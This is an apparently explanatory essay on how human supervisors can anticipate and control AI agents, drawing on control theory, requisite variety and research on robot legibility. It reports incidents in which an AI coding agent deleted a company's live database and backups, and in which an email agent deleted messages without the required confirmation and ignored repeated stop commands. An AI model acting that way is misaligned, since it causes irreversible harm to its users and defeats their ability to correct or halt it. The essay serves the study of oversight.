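# Feedforward control and the predictability of AI agents to their human supervisors

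## How a supervisor controls an agent by reacting and by anticipating

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of its own actions, such as running code, browsing the web or changing files. Its supervisor is the person who sets the task, watches the work and can redirect or stop the agent. The supervisor can keep the work on course in two ways. Feedback control means correcting a process after seeing it deviate from the desired course. Feedforward control, also called anticipatory control, means forecasting what the process will do and acting on that forecast before it deviates.

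A thermostat works by feedback. It compares the temperature of a room with the setting and turns on the heating once the room is too cold, so it doesn't need a weather forecast. A driver who slows down before a bend works by feedforward. The car is still on course, but the driver expects it to go off course if it keeps its speed. A driver who brakes only when the tyres begin to slide is using feedback, and may brake too late.

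### What each kind of control requires

Feedback control requires little knowledge of the process being controlled. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control-engineering textbook, lists thermostats among the early examples and names robustness to uncertainty as one of feedback's two key properties. The controller measures the gap between the actual and desired values and acts to close it, so it keeps working even when the process changes. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of teaching slides on the control of chemical plants, adds that feedback responds to deviations from any source and doesn't need a mathematical model of the process. But feedback acts only after a deviation has occurred. It works poorly when the process responds slowly or after a long delay, and it cannot work at all without measuring the relevant quantity while the process runs.

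The slides illustrate the difference with a boiler drum, a vessel in which water turns to steam. A feedback controller measures the water level and adjusts the inflow. The drum holds little liquid, so the level is very sensitive to sudden changes in how much steam the rest of the plant uses. A feedforward controller instead measures the outflow of steam and adjusts the inflow to match before the level changes.

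The calculation behind this is short in its simplest form. Let a disturbance of size $d$ shift the level by $K_d d$, and let a corrective action of size $u$ shift it by $K_p u$. The two shifts cancel when they add up to zero, which gives

$$u = -\frac{K_d}{K_p}\,d.$$

So the controller needs a measurement of $d$, and it also needs to know how the process responds to the disturbance ($K_d$) and to the correction ($K_p$). A feedback controller can manage without knowing $K_d$ or $K_p$. If the correction takes ten minutes longer to take effect than the disturbance does, exact cancellation would require the controller to act ten minutes before the disturbance arrives. A device that responds only to what it has already measured can't do this, so engineers settle for an approximation. A human supervisor might do better, but only with some way to see the disturbance coming ten minutes ahead.

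In practice, plants use both. Feedforward removes most of the effect of the disturbances that engineers can measure, and feedback corrects for errors in the model, errors in the measurements, and disturbances that nobody measured. In *The Control of Unpredictable Systems*, Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund (2002) start from Ashby's law, which holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the process it regulates. They argue that feedforward alone would require perfect knowledge of every possible disturbance, which no operator ever has. They add that deviations are a regulator's source of information about its own performance, so the better it prevents them, the less information it has for improving. A supervisor who prevents every problem in advance has the same difficulty, because the absence of a mishap is poor evidence that the forecast was right.

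### A database move overnight

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move customer records to a new database overnight so that staff can use it at eight in the morning. The supervisor is a database administrator who checks on the agent from home.

At two o'clock the administrator opens a few of the copied records and sees that the phone numbers have lost their leading zeros. The agent has stored them as numbers, but the old database stored them as text. The administrator stops the agent, tells it to use text, and has it copy those records again. This is feedback control. It fixes the error, but it takes a few extra hours and depends on the administrator having looked at the right column.

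Now suppose the administrator watched the same agent move a smaller set of records last month and remembers that it made this choice then. Before the overnight run, the administrator adds a line to the task saying that phone numbers must stay as text. This is feedforward control of the same fault. Adding the line takes a minute, and no records need to be copied again. But this approach depends entirely on the prediction that the agent will handle phone numbers tonight roughly as it did a month ago.

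The case for anticipating is much stronger when a fault is hard to undo. If the agent also deletes the old tables as it goes, to free disk space, the original phone numbers are gone by two o'clock. The administrator can still observe the deviation, stop the agent and give it better instructions, but can't recover the numbers without a backup.

### Supervisor and agent as one system

In cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines control things together, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed describing such arrangements without first separating the person from the machine. They define a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience to keep things from drifting into disorder. A joint cognitive system consists of two or more of these, natural or artificial, working towards an overall goal. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of their two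 books on the subject, Bade (2008) stresses that they saw the parts as acting together, not merely interacting, and that they analysed the whole by what it does.

Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, treat driver and car as a single system because a modern car has automated functions that sometimes take over from the driver and sometimes run alongside. They define this joint system as in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if it can avoid the unwanted outcomes of those that do. By this definition, a supervisor and agent who never foresee anything but always recover in time are in control. Anticipation matters where recovery would fail or be too burdensome.

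Johansson and colleagues point out that the boundary of a joint system depends on the question. If the system includes both the administrator and the agent, the process they control is the database move, but if it includes only the administrator, the agent is part of the process to be controlled. Both boundaries are legitimate, and a supervisor switches between them during the night. The administrator can treat the agent somewhat like a colleague while it behaves as expected, but has to manage it once it does something odd, and its predictability then becomes the issue.

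Hollnagel's contextual control model describes control from moment to moment as a loop. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to airline pilots and their automation. In the loop, the current understanding of the situation directs action on the process. Those actions, together with outside events and disturbances, produce new events and feedback, which revise the understanding. In the database example, the administrator understands that the agent is copying the customer table and should finish by four, so they leave it running. Another team's backup job then slows the server. The administrator sees far fewer copied records in the log than expected and concludes that the move will not finish by four, and perhaps not by eight.

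Even a supervisor who only reacts relies on expectation. Johansson and colleagues argue that people can in principle detect only the deviations they know to be possible, and in practice mostly detect those they expect. An experienced driver notices the slight unsteadiness of a soft tyre because they know what it means, while a novice, busy with the pedals, does not. An administrator who expects missing records will count the records, and the total will be correct even if every phone number is wrong. Unpredictable behaviour therefore makes feedback harder too, though it hurts feedforward more directly.

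Control also depends on what the supervisor can see. Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods distinguished a tool that extends an operator's own reach from one that interprets the process for the operator. With the second kind, the operator's understanding may come to depend on how the process looks on the surface. An administrator who follows the night's work only through the agent's progress messages is in that position.

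### Four modes of control

The loop can be more or less orderly. Hollnagel treated control as a continuous scale with four modes along it. Woltjer and colleagues summarise these modes by four characteristics.

| Control mode | Number of goals | Time felt to be available | Evaluation of outcomes | Basis for choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
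| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habits and associations |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random choice |

The last column matters most here. In strategic control, a person looks well ahead and chooses actions from a model of what will happen. In tactical control, the person looks less far ahead but still works from a plan or from experience of similar situations. In opportunistic control, the person picks the next action from the current context alone, mainly from whatever stands out in it, according to Hollnagel's definition as quoted in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task* by Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues. In scrambled control, the choice is close to random. Feedforward control therefore belongs to the strategic and tactical modes. An administrator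 in opportunistic mode may take a backup out of habit, and it may prevent a loss, but the administrator has not forecast the agent's behaviour.

Control is strategic when the administrator thinks through the whole migration before it starts, including what staff will need at eight and what the agent is likely to get wrong. It is tactical when the administrator follows a migration checklist and compares each stage with the last such job. It is opportunistic when the administrator answers whichever alert is flashing, and scrambled when the administrator restarts things in the hope that one of them helps.

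This scheme has some experimental support. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues had 24 teams of four run a simulated gas network for about an hour each, balancing supply against demand that changed without warning. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. A second researcher independently coded three of the recordings and largely agreed. The teams changed mode 280 times, and all but five changes were to a neighbouring mode, which suggests that the four modes form an ordered scale. Teams moved out of strategic control 19 times and into it only five times. About three quarters of the participants were students, and the coders knew the model they were testing, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

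Feigh and colleagues studied how the time available affects a person's control mode. They had noticed that airline managers weigh many alternatives on a quiet day, but on a badly disrupted one may just delay the whole fleet by an hour. In their experiment, 16 undergraduates repaired the disrupted schedule of a small fictional airline within 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes, then rated their own control mode. They reported less orderly control with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18, but a more orderly mode did not reliably produce a better schedule. Some of the poor schedules came from participants who reported tactical control with only 3 minutes, and Feigh and colleagues suspect that they tried to plan more than the time allowed. If so, anticipating can also hurt a supervisor's performance when the forecast takes longer to make than the situation permits.

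A single loop in a single mode is too simple to describe most real work, so Hollnagel and Woods's extended control model has several loops running at once, some anticipatory and others reactive. In the version by Hollnagel and colleagues, a driver corrects the car's position by feedback in under a second while also watching for hazards ahead and heading for a destination chosen before the journey.

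The administrator can likewise plan for the morning and still respond to an alert. The driver can slow down before the bend because the bend is visible and the car handles at this speed much as it did yesterday. But the administrator has far less information to plan with if the agent stored phone numbers one way last month and stores them another way tonight, or if its plan is unreadable or unlike anything the administrator has seen before. How predictable must an agent be for its supervisor to do better by acting in advance than by waiting to see what it does? And what happens to the supervisor's control when the agent is less predictable than that?

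## What a supervisor may need to foresee

How predictable an agent has to be depends on what its supervisor is trying to predict. A supervisor who calls an agent predictable may mean that it will get the job done, that it will take the usual steps, or that it will stop when told to. An agent can be predictable in one of these ways and not in the others.

### Five objects of prediction

A supervisor may want to forecast five things about a task.

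| Object of prediction | Example in the database move | What a forecast lets the administrator do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether all the records are correct at eight | Tell staff whether to expect the new database |
| Actions on the way | Whether the agent deletes the old tables as it copies | Take a backup, or forbid the deletion |
| Timing and cost | When the copying ends and how much disk space it uses | Move another team's job to a different hour |
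| Conditions of failure | Whether the agent mishandles numbers that start with zero | Handle those columns by hand |
| Response to correction | Whether the agent stops when told to | Decide whether to rely on a stop command |

If the agent has done forty such moves and the records were correct every time, the administrator can predict with some confidence that they will be correct again. But on some nights the agent kept the old tables until the end, and on others it deleted each one after copying it. If another team's report reads the old tables at three in the morning, the administrator can't tell whether that report will run.

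The opposite problem arises when an agent follows a fixed script. The administrator knows every command in advance but may not know whether the result will be right, because the old database holds twenty years of entries that nobody has looked at. The same script may also take two hours one night and seven the next.

Some actions finish too quickly for a supervisor to correct them through feedback. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent used a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The task was routine, so a forecast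 that it would probably succeed would have seemed reasonable. But nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so preventing the loss would have required somebody to foresee that particular action.

Supervisors can easily overlook how an agent responds to correction, because they have no reason to interrupt a run that goes well. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When she gave it her real inbox in February 2026, it began deleting emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. She repeatedly told it to stop, without success. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. Yue said that the agent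 had lost her instruction during context compaction, when an agent condenses its record of earlier work to save space, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports. Her weeks of testing had given her some evidence of how the agent sorted email but hardly any of what it would do when she tried to stop it.

### Mutual predictability

The idea that people and machines need to be predictable to each other is older than today's agents. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They started from how people work together, which requires them to agree to cooperate, predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain shared knowledge. People can plan their own part of closely linked work only if they can foresee what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to do this through long experience together, while bureaucracies with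 high staff turnover use fixed procedures instead.

On this view, a supervisor and an agent must each be able to predict what the other will do. The administrator needs to know whether the agent will delete the old tables. If the agent can foresee that the administrator will check the records at two, it can put off anything irreversible until after the check. Sometimes the most useful signal is a warning that normal expectations no longer hold. Klein, Woods and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital who turns on the emergency blinkers so that other drivers stop relying on the usual rules.

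They also saw a conflict between predictability and adaptability. A machine that adjusts to circumstances, or to its operator's habits, may become harder to predict, and operators may then hesitate to adjust their own habits to it. They argued this from experience with automation and didn't test it in an experiment. The argument also seems to hold better for some predictions than for others. An agent that finds its own way around a full disk is more likely to finish by eight, so the outcome is easier to predict. But the administrator will find it harder to predict whether the agent will compress files, ask for more space or delete something.

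In *Coactive Design*, Johnson et al. turned several of the ten challenges into three requirements for designers of robots that work with people. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means that each party can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a timely warning. An agent can meet one requirement and fail another. A live log of every command makes the database agent observable, but the administrator may still not know what the next command will be. If the agent accepts no instructions once it has started, the administrator gains little from being able to foresee at one o'clock that the disk will be full at three.

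Johnson et al. advise designers to provide enough of all three for the work, and warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. The administrator doesn't need to foresee the order in which the agent copies two hundred tables if nothing depends on the order.

### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

Johnson et al. used "predictability" both for actions that match what people expect and for actions that reveal what will come next. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) had already separated these meanings in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They modelled both mathematically and found that the two can conflict. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

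A robot arm might reach for the right-hand cup of two standing side by side. An observer would expect it to take the direct path, but the first half of that path would serve equally well for the left-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the right instead, the observer knows the goal sooner, though the path is longer and less expected.

The models assume that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, which is high for long or fast movements. The most predictable path from the start $S$ to the goal $G$ is the cheapest one. Now suppose that the arm has moved from $S$ to some point $Q$. The observer's probability that it is heading for $G$ is

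$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\!\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G),$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The fraction compares the path so far, completed as cheaply as possible, with the cheapest path from the start. If the movement so far would be a large detour on the way to $G$, then $G$ becomes unlikely. The most legible path is the one that keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible along the way, with extra weight on the early part.

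Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared legible and predictable motion with 18 people and a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching tea ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one in a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. The gain in total task time was smaller and not statistically significant, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess.

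The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, although by definition it was less so. In a follow-up with 16 people who only had to say which motion matched their expectation, about 70 per cent chose the predictable one. The first group seem to have decided afterwards that they had expected the motion that helped them. A supervisor's impression of how predictable an agent is may therefore be a poor measure of what they could have foreseen.

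A supervisor usually knows the overall goal, because they set it, but not the purpose of each step. If the database agent measures the free disk space, it may be planning the next copy or preparing to delete old tables. If it means to delete tables, it would act more legibly by listing them first. The mathematics of legible arm movements is harder to apply to database commands, because people have a good sense of which arm movements are efficient but may have no such sense for commands.

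### Inferring the rest of a plan from its start

A supervisor who looks in at two o'clock has seen part of the work and wants to foresee the remainder. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, defined a measure for this situation. The *t*-predictability of a plan is the probability that an observer who knows the goal $G$ and the starting state $S$, and who has seen the first $t$ actions, correctly infers all the others:

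$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T \mid S, G, a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

With $t = 0$ this is ordinary predictability, since the observer has to guess the whole plan from the goal. To calculate it, Fisac and colleagues assume that observers expect cheaper plans more often than expensive ones. If $r$ is one way to finish and $c(r)$ is its cost, the observer gives it the probability

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-\beta c(r')}},$$

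where the sum covers every possible way to finish, and $\beta$ expresses how strongly the observer expects efficiency. Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose that two ways to finish remain. If they cost 4 and 4.2 units, the observer gives the cheaper one a probability of about 55 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. If they cost 4 and 7, it gets about 95 per cent. A planner can therefore make an agent more predictable by choosing first steps after which only one sensible continuation is left, even if those steps are slightly inefficient.

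Fisac and colleagues tried this on robots that had to visit five or six points. In one layout, the shortest route began at point 5, which made point 4 the obvious next stop but left the order of the other three unclear. A route that began at point 1 was longer, but after that most people would expect 2, 3, 4, 5. In an online experiment, 200 people saw the first one or two stops of a robot's route, or none, and predicted the rest. Their accuracy correlated closely with the model's predictions (0.87 across layouts and conditions). They generally predicted best when the planner was designed for the number of stops they saw, but when they saw two, the planner designed for two stops was not significantly better than the planner designed for one stop.

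Designing the robot for two visible stops made its later moves easier to predict, but many participants found its first moves odd or misleading. Some were frustrated by the robot even though they predicted its later moves well.

A smaller study tested whether better predictions helped people act in advance. Fourteen participants steered a toy robot to disable sensors at the third, fourth and fifth points on a second robot's route before that robot reached them. They succeeded more often when the second robot's first move made the rest of its route clear than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. This is a simple case of feedforward control, because the participants knew every point the robot could visit, whereas an administrator can't list every way an agent might finish a database move.

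The measure is also stricter than supervision requires, because it counts a prediction as wrong if any later action differs from what was predicted. An administrator who is worried only about the agent deleting the old tables can add up the probabilities of all the continuations that include the deletion. If there are ten equally likely continuations and all of them include it, the administrator has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the full sequence but can be certain that the agent will delete the tables.

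An agent can meet its supervisor's expectations so far without helping them foresee what it will do next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes explicable behaviour, which fits one of the plans the observer expects, from predictable behaviour, which reduces the number of ways the plan could continue. Copying the customer table first is explicable, but it fits both a plan that keeps the old tables and a plan that deletes them, so the administrator is no better able to predict whether the agent will delete them.

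### Foreseeing where an agent will succeed

Often the supervisor's question is simply whether the agent can handle a particular job. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research field centred on that question. It defines predictability as how well people can anticipate "validity indicators", meaning measurable results such as correctness, safety, energy use or response time. On this account, forecasting every step is impractical and may be undesirable, since people also use AI to produce things they couldn't have produced themselves.

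The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average success rate of 62.5 per cent. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy the weather is. Success for cars C and D depends on both, while E and F show no simple pattern. A passenger can look at a map to decide whether to travel in car A, but knows little more about car E than its average success rate.

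In simplified form, the paper's measure of unpredictability is

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V \mid x),\, v)\big].$$

$x$ stands for the task, the AI system and the user, $\hat p(V \mid x)$ is the forecast of how well things will go, and $v$ is how well they actually went. $S$ is a penalty for the forecast's error, such as the squared error. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasting methods available within a budget $b$ of data, time or computing. $Q$ is the average penalty for the best method in $\mathcal{F}_b$.

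Suppose the database agent copies 70 per cent of tables correctly and the administrator can see no pattern in its failures. The administrator's best forecast for every table is a 0.7 probability of success, and the average squared error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Now suppose the administrator learns that the agent fails on exactly the tables that contain phone numbers. The forecast error drops to zero, even though the agent copies no better than before. The administrator's time budget also matters, because a pattern that a statistician could find in a month of logs does not help an administrator who has only five minutes to look for it.

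*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which people can expect a system to work. More exactly, the envelope is the largest set of situations in which the expected result and the accuracy of the forecasts each meet a threshold. An agent that often fails can still be useful if the supervisor knows the envelope and keeps the agent inside it. For the database agent, the envelope might be every table without phone numbers.

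The paper also distinguishes forecasts made before a system runs from checks on its output afterwards, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers. The checks are easier because the output is there to inspect. But when an agent works on a live database, its output is changes to that database, so a check may come too late unless the agent works on a copy first.

The administrator can't use a forecast of success for the whole job to decide when to step in during the night. The framework can cover this if the administrator picks a narrower indicator, such as whether the agent leaves the old tables alone until somebody has checked the copies. To pick that indicator, the administrator must have thought of the danger beforehand.

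### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

A chess novice can be nearly certain of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When Vinge proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent character, an editor told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

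*Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play equally well by making those moves. So when its programmers built a better player than themselves, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves. They could still expect it to steer the game towards a win, and they could be more confident of this as it became stronger.

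Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with an invented player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an observer would have given to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of each move is the same for both players, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play much worse. The observer can't work out where all the possible sequences of moves lead, so knowing how a player chooses its moves adds information that the move-by-move forecast lacks. For example, a startling move is probably good if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

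This is a sound reason to hand a whole task to a capable agent, but it is much less help to a supervisor deciding whether to intervene. In chess, the rules define winning exactly, so a player who wins by a bizarre sacrifice has still won. But a database agent might complete a data move as asked and still destroy data the company needed, by deleting the old tables to free disk space. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* similarly says that people could expect a superintelligent system whose goals differ from ours to achieve those goals, without being able to foresee its specific actions.

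Surprises are also harder to interpret when the supervisor isn't sure how competent the agent is. Suppose the administrator is 90 per cent confident that the agent is handling tonight's job well, and that an agent doing well makes a strange-looking move 5 per cent of the time, while an agent in trouble makes one 30 per cent of the time. After one strange move, the administrator's confidence should fall to $0.045/(0.045+0.03)$, or 60 per cent. The agent is still probably doing well, but a 40 per cent chance of trouble is a good reason to stop and look if the next step can't be undone.

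The novice at the chessboard also has the advantage of knowing that a strong chess program won't reach out and upset the board, even though the novice can't imagine everything it might do on the board (Arbital, *Cognitive uncontainability*). An agent's equivalent of the board is whatever its access allows it to change. PocketOS's agent could change a great deal because it had access to live systems. Fixed limits on an agent's access can reduce what it is able to change.

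Yudkowsky adds that the argument may fail in simple, closed domains, where people already know the best way to play. Much of the work people give to agents is closer to this than to championship chess. The administrator could have written the database move by hand, so if the agent's steps are still hard to foresee, superior skill is probably not the reason. The steps may instead vary from run to run, which would make the agent more like RandomBlue.

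### Explainability, reliability and trust

Predictability is different from explainability. An explanation gives the reason an agent did something, and it may come only afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel to distinguish anticipating a failure from explaining it. An administrator may know that an agent always fails on tables with phone numbers without knowing why. Explanations can help with forecasting if they reveal a cause that will operate again. But a language model can also produce a plausible, human-sounding explanation that is false, and a supervisor who relies on it may forecast worse than before.

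Reliability is how often an agent does what people want. An agent that always succeeds is reliable and its outcomes are predictable, though it may reach them in a different way each time. An agent that always fails is just as predictable but useless, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends weighing predictability together with performance. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and fails without warning in the rest is hard to supervise, because it is reliable enough to use every night but the administrator can't tell in advance which nights it will fail.

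Unlike the other two, trust is an attitude of the supervisor, and it can be mistaken. In the tea experiment by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, people worked out the robot's goal much faster with legible motion, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Yue's trust in OpenClaw grew over weeks in which it handled a test inbox well, so she connected it to her real one.

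## How good a forecast must be before acting on it pays

Any forecast about an agent can fail, as Summer Yue's did. A supervisor who insisted on certainty would never act in advance, so supervisors need to know how much an uncertain forecast is worth and when acting on it is better than waiting. Part of the answer comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which describes the limits on what a controller can do with the information it has. The rest comes from short calculations about time, delay and loss.

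### The law of requisite variety

Johansson and colleagues based their claim about feedforward on a law of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby derived the law from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, each disturbance produces a different outcome.

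Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns. By changing column each time, the regulator can get the same outcome for three rows at most, and then it has to accept a new one. Nine rows therefore produce at least three different outcomes. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the logarithms of the number of possible disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

The law is an arithmetical fact about tables, so no new device can violate it. Ashby also expressed it in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can take in as information and pass on as action. Hollnagel (2024) says in everyday terms that a regulator loses control when something happens that it can't recognise or can't respond to.

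*Safety management* (Wahlström and Rollenhagen, 2014) reports that before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plants handled emergencies with responses worked out in advance. The reasoning was that an emergency requires a fast and accurate response, and that people calculate better beforehand than on the spot. The drawback was that covering every situation required a large stock of instructions.

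A supervisor whose agent could do thousands of different things may not need a separate response for each, because disturbances rarely vary as freely as they could. Ashby called any such restriction a constraint. A device that predicts an aircraft's path is useful to an anti-aircraft gunner only because aircraft can't jump from any point in the sky to any other, and it is useful to exactly the extent that their movement is constrained. Similarly, a database agent that makes four yes-or-no choices seems to have 16 possible behaviours. If the administrator discovers that the last three choices always follow from the first, only two behaviours remain, and two prepared responses are enough.

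### Acting on causes and acting on errors

In Ashby's game the regulator sees the disturbance before the outcome occurs. A mouse does the same when it sees a cat approaching and runs for its hole before it is clawed. A thermostat works by feedback, so it acts only after the temperature has changed.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, called feedforward and feedback control "cause-controlled" and "error-controlled" regulation. Their example was a cow in a stream of icy air. A centre in the cow's brain triggers more heat production when the blood cools, but ordinarily the skin senses the cold first, and the blood temperature rises without falling first. The error-controlled reflex is only a reserve. Conant and Ashby considered error control primitive and inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas control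 by causes can in principle leave none.

An error-controlled regulator gets its information from the errors it removes. The better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it gets about the disturbances still arriving. Ashby nevertheless thought error control was very important in practice, because small errors can give enough information to prevent large ones. For example, a thirsty animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies, so it can find water before then.

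This defence of feedback depends on errors starting small and growing. A supervisor can respond to small errors while an agent is slowly filling a disk, but an agent that deletes a live database with one command produces no small errors first, so the supervisor has to act on the causes of the deletion before it happens.

### Four behaviours and two bits

The database move illustrates how much a partial forecast is worth. Suppose the disk will fill up at three in the morning, and the agent is equally likely to respond in any of four ways. The administrator can prepare for one of them before going to bed. The outcomes in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

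| What the agent does | Prepared for deletion | Prepared for compression | Prepared for a transfer | Prepared for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the old tables | Fine | Late | Over budget | Data lost |
| Compresses them | Data lost | Fine | Late | Over budget |
| Transfers them elsewhere | Over budget | Data lost | Fine | Late |
| Halts the copying | Late | Over budget | Data lost | Fine |

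Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities $p_i$ it is $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, which gives 2 bits for four equally likely behaviours. An administrator who knows only these probabilities has a one-in-four chance of a good night whichever preparation they choose, and the outcome also has 2 bits of uncertainty. If they know exactly what the agent will do, they can always choose the matching preparation, and no uncertainty remains.

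Now suppose the administrator learns only which pair of actions to expect: either the agent will delete or compress the tables, or it will transfer them or halt. They could prepare for deletion when they expect the first pair and for a transfer when they expect the second. They could instead prepare for compression and for a halt. Either plan works on half the nights, but on the other half the first plan loses data and the second runs late. The administrator would much prefer the second plan, although the forecast removes one bit of uncertainty in both cases.

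Information doesn't help without enough responses to use it. An administrator who can prepare only for a deletion or a transfer is left with at least two kinds of outcome, even if they know exactly what the agent will do.

In practice, forecasts of a single behaviour are more common than certainty about a pair. If the administrator names one behaviour and is right 80 per cent of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three, the forecast carries about 0.96 bits. That is slightly less than the 1 bit from knowing the pair for certain, yet four nights in five are fine instead of one in two. The number of bits therefore limits how far the administrator can reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how good the results are.

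### The general bound

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that this limit of one bit for one bit holds generally. They compared open-loop control, in which the controller acts without information about the current state of the system, with closed-loop control, in which its action depends on such information. If $\Delta H$ is the reduction in the system's entropy, then

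$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Here $X$ is the state of the system and $C$ is the state of the controller, which determines its action. $I(X;C)$ is their mutual information, the number of bits one reveals about the other. Engineers often count feedforward as open-loop control, but a forecast that carries information about tonight's run contributes to $I(X;C)$. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, specifies that $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ must be the best reduction from any starting distribution, not just from the actual one.

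Their simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller flips it without knowing the state, the system is still equally likely to be in either one. A controller that knows the state can always bring it to 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. But if the controller could also force the system to 0 from either state, it wouldn't need the information. Similarly, an administrator who makes the old tables read-only doesn't need to forecast whether the agent will try to delete them.

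Under this bound, a controller needs more information when the process becomes less certain over time. Touchette and Lloyd applied the bound to a chaotic system, in which small differences grow quickly. If the uncertainty doubles at every step and no available action slows this down, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty growing. One good forecast at the start of the night would not be enough to control such an agent until morning.

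*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that later work extended the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions. This matters because an outcome can have low entropy and still be bad. For example, if an administrator wiped the database every night, the outcome would be perfectly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control requires more than limiting entropy. It also requires a preference between outcomes, which Wahlström and Rollenhagen list as one of four necessary conditions for control. The other three are a model that predicts what actions will lead to, a way to determine the system's state, and a way to change that state.

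### Whether a supervisor needs a model of the agent

Writers on control often quote another result by Ashby, the good regulator theorem. Its slogan is the title of his 1970 paper with Conant, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Hollnagel presents the theorem as another way of stating the law of requisite variety. Taken literally, the slogan would mean that nobody can supervise an agent well without a model of it.

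Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result. In their set-up, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and the best regulator is the one that gives the outcome the lowest entropy. Suppose that in one state a regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. It could lower the entropy by making the response that leads to the more common outcome overall more often, so it isn't the best regulator. An optimal regulator's responses to any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator makes only one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this a model because it maps the states of the system onto the regulator's responses.

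In the four-by-four case, a list that pairs each behaviour with its preparation is a model in this sense. If one backup dealt equally well with everything the agent might do, the rule "always take a backup" would also qualify, though few people would call it a model of the agent.

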